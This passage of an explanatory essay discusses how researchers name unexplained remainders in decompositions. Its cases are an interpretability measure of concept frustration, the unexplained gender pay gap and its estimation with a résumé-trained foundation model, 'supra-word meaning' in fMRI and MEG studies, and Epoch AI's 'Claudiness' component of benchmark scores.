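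The researchers then tested their measure of frustration on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns. For each task, they trained one model with two concepts and another with the same two plus a third, frustrating concept. For sarcasm, the first two concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was sentiment intensity. The measure compares the directions that represent the concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and gives more weight to differences that affect the prediction. By this measure, the first two concepts conflicted less when the model also had the third.

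This is weak evidence that the measure would work in practice. The p-value was 0.0488 on both tasks, and it came from ten training runs on largely the same data. Parisini and colleagues also chose the missing concepts themselves. At best, the tests show that the measure can signal that a concept is missing, but somebody would still have to work out what it is.

### The unexplained pay gap

The best-known remainder with a name comes from labour economics. The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits the difference between two groups' average pay. It divides a gap between averages instead of a variance, but it raises the same question about what is left over. Write μ_m(x) and μ_w(x) for the average pay of men and women with career history x, usually on a log scale, and E_m and E_w for averages over men's and women's career histories. Then

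$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{E_w[\mu_w(x)-\mu_m(x)]}_{\text{unexplained}} + \underbrace{E_w[\mu_m(x)]-E_m[\mu_m(x)]}_{\text{explained}}$$

Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women have senior jobs. Men earn $40 an hour in senior jobs and $20 in junior ones, while women earn $36 and $19. The averages are $32.00 for men and $24.10 for women, a gap of $7.90. If women kept their jobs but received men's pay for them, they would average $26.00. The difference in jobs therefore explains $6.00 of the gap, and $1.90 (24%) is unexplained. This split depends on a convention, because we averaged the pay differences over women's jobs. If we had used men's jobs, the unexplained part would be $2.80 (35%).

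The unexplained part of the pay gap between men and women may not all be discrimination, because researchers can compare careers only on the variables they have. Calling it discrimination is natural, since a man and a woman with the same career should earn about the same if employers ignore gender. Alan Blinder's 1973 article, one of the works the method is named after, has "Wage Discrimination" in its title.

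*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) tested how much the remainder depends on those variables. Earlier studies had usually summarized a career with a few variables, such as years of experience and one of about 20 broad occupations. Vafa and colleagues used CAREER, a model trained on about 24 million online résumés to predict people's next jobs. They adapted it in three ways to a survey of American families from 1990 to 2019, so that it could use each worker's full job history.

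| Adjusted for | Women's pay relative to men's | Share of the log pay gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.5% | 100% |
| summary variables | 88.6% | 47% |
| full history, projection method | 90.4% | 40% |
| full history, multi-task method | 90.7% | 38% |
| full history, difference-based method | 93.4% | 27% |

By these estimates, some of what an earlier study might have called discrimination reflected differences in job history that its variables missed. For example, 83% of managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians are men, and this group earns more than other managers. Their job history doesn't fully explain their higher pay either. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these managers may have different skills or do different jobs that the survey's occupation codes don't distinguish.

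Missing information biases the split only if it is related to both pay and gender. Vafa and colleagues express the bias as the average product of two errors that arise when the model's summary replaces the full history. One error is in expected pay, and the other is in a quantity based on the odds that a person with that history is a woman. The model that best predicts pay therefore may not best estimate the unexplained gap. Ordinary fine-tuning predicted pay with an R² of 0.515, compared with 0.468 and 0.503 for two of the three new methods (the third does not predict pay directly). But in simulations where the researchers set the true gap, all three new methods estimated it more accurately than ordinary fine-tuning did.

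The range from 90.4% to 93.4% is much wider than the reported standard errors of 0.1 percentage points, which leave out the uncertainty from training the models. The researchers prefer the difference-based estimate of 93.4% because it had the best score on a validation test. However, its lead on that test over the projection method, which gave 90.4%, was within the margin of error.

The explained part can contain discrimination too. If the employers in the example refuse to promote women, they cause the difference in senior jobs, but the decomposition still counts all $6.00 as explained. The unexplained gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on discrimination. Vafa and colleagues call it simply "unexplained". They suggest that a large unexplained gap may call for action on bargaining and fairness in setting pay, and that a gap due to career histories may call for action on career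 paths.

### Composed meaning in the brain

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, named a remainder that they had made by subtraction. They wanted to find out where the brain represents "supra-word meaning", which is what words mean together beyond what each means alone. "Mary finished the apple", for example, implies eating, although no word in the sentence says so. Their method had three steps:

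1. Take the activations of the language model ELMo as it reads a text.
2. Use ridge regression to predict these activations from the separate embeddings of 25 consecutive words, and subtract the prediction.
3. Use the remainder to predict the brain activity of people reading the same text.

The argument for the name is that ELMo does well on tasks that require combining words, so its activations should contain some composed meaning. Once the contribution of individual words is removed, at least part of the remainder should be composed meaning.

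Nine people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book during fMRI scans. The full activations predicted activity in all eight brain regions examined, which earlier studies had linked to language and meaning. The remainder predicted activity in only two, at the front and back of the temporal lobe. Over the whole cortex, its predictions were significant in about 5–10% of voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. This is a share of locations, not of variance. Scans of six people watching a film gave similar results. In MEG recordings from eight readers, the full activations predicted a great deal, but the remainder predicted nothing. Toneva and colleagues suggested that the brain may maintain composed meaning through a mechanism that MEG can't detect.

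The journal's reviewers questioned the name in their reports, published in *Nature Computational Science*'s *Peer Review Information* (2022). Katrin Erk proposed thinking of the remainder as "XYZ" for now, because nobody had shown what it contained. Another reviewer pointed out that a linear formula can't predict the meaning of "two hundred" or "kick the bucket" from the separate words, but for very different reasons. The first phrase involves multiplication, and the second is an idiom.

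In response, Toneva and colleagues kept "supra-word meaning" for the linguistic phenomenon and called the list of numbers a "supra-word embedding", which satisfied Erk. They also explained that listing some of the embedding's contents would not be enough, because even if it contains three kinds of information, X, Y and Z, it may also contain an unmeasured W that accounts for the brain predictions. They recommend labelling the text for X, Y and Z, removing each combination of them from the embedding, and checking how the predictions change.

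The subtraction can also fail because it uses the wrong formula. If one of ELMo's activations depends on the square of a number in a single word's embedding, a linear regression may not remove it, even though it concerns only one word. Toneva and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The remainder's contents also depend on the language model, since a remainder made from GPT-2 predicted two further brain regions. These problems make the MEG result harder to interpret, because if the remainder is mostly something other than composed meaning, its absence from MEG doesn't tell us how the brain maintains composed meaning.

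### "Claudiness"

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gave a name to variance in AI models' test scores that general capability left unexplained. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second at right angles to the first that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests, and Epoch AI called it "general capability".

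The second component was only "borderline significant" in a comparison with random data. Its largest positive weights were on benchmarks where models act as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its largest negative weights were on two vision benchmarks (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The author thought it looked like being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The author argues that this fits the public impression of Anthropic's priorities.

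However, the five lowest-ranked models were all from OpenAI, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so "OpenAI-ness" with the sign reversed would fit equally well. The author's first description, which mentions skills instead of a company, would also fit. Another page by Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Subject-specific skills therefore probably account for some of the variance beyond general capability, whichever company made the model.

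The way Epoch AI handled missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models. Models from the same company are often similar, so their estimated scores may be more alike than their real scores would have been.

The name "Claudiness" also covers much less of the variance than the title's equation suggests. About half of the variance lies outside the first component, and Claudiness is only part of that half. The rest is spread over many smaller components that look like noise. The post presents the result as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

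### Testing a proposed name

Suppose somebody claims that originality accounts for the 30 units of variance in essay grades that the text can predict but the named concepts can't. The following tests would give the claim proper support:

1. *Measure originality directly.* Raters need a written rule, and they should apply it without seeing the grades or the errors of the concept model. Otherwise "original" may come to mean "got a better grade than expected".
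2. *Predict the gain, then check it on new essays.* If originality is unrelated to the other concepts, accounts for all 30 units and has a reliability of 0.7, R² should rise from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.41. If it rises only to 0.23, originality accounts for about 0.03/0.7, or 4.3 units, and nearly 26 units still have no name.
3. *Give the old concepts a fair chance.* Correct their scores for noise and let the formula include curves and interactions. Originality should improve on this stronger model as well as on the original one.
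4. *Compare it with rival candidates.* Humour might produce the same gain. If neither humour nor originality adds anything once the other is in the regression, the data don't favour either name. An analyst who tries a hundred candidates also needs fresh essays to test the winner.
5. *Intervene.* Rewrite some essays to make them more original, change as little else as possible, and randomly assign the versions to teachers.

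The last test is the strongest evidence that originality affects grades, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance originality explains. As with refusals in the chatbot data, a feature with a large effect may explain little variance if it is rare.

Researchers can test the other names in similar ways. To test for discrimination, they can send employers job applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. This tests hiring decisions directly, but it can't measure how much of the pay gap those decisions cause. To test for composed meaning, researchers could compare sentences such as "John gives Mary an apple" and "Mary gives John an apple", which contain the same words but describe different events. If the remainder represents composed meaning, it should differ between the two sentences in a way that predicts differences in brain activity.

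The best way to test what the Claudiness component reflects is to score a model from another company that has also concentrated on agentic coding. That model should score high too if the component reflects skill at agentic coding, but only later Claude models should if it reflects something particular to Claude.
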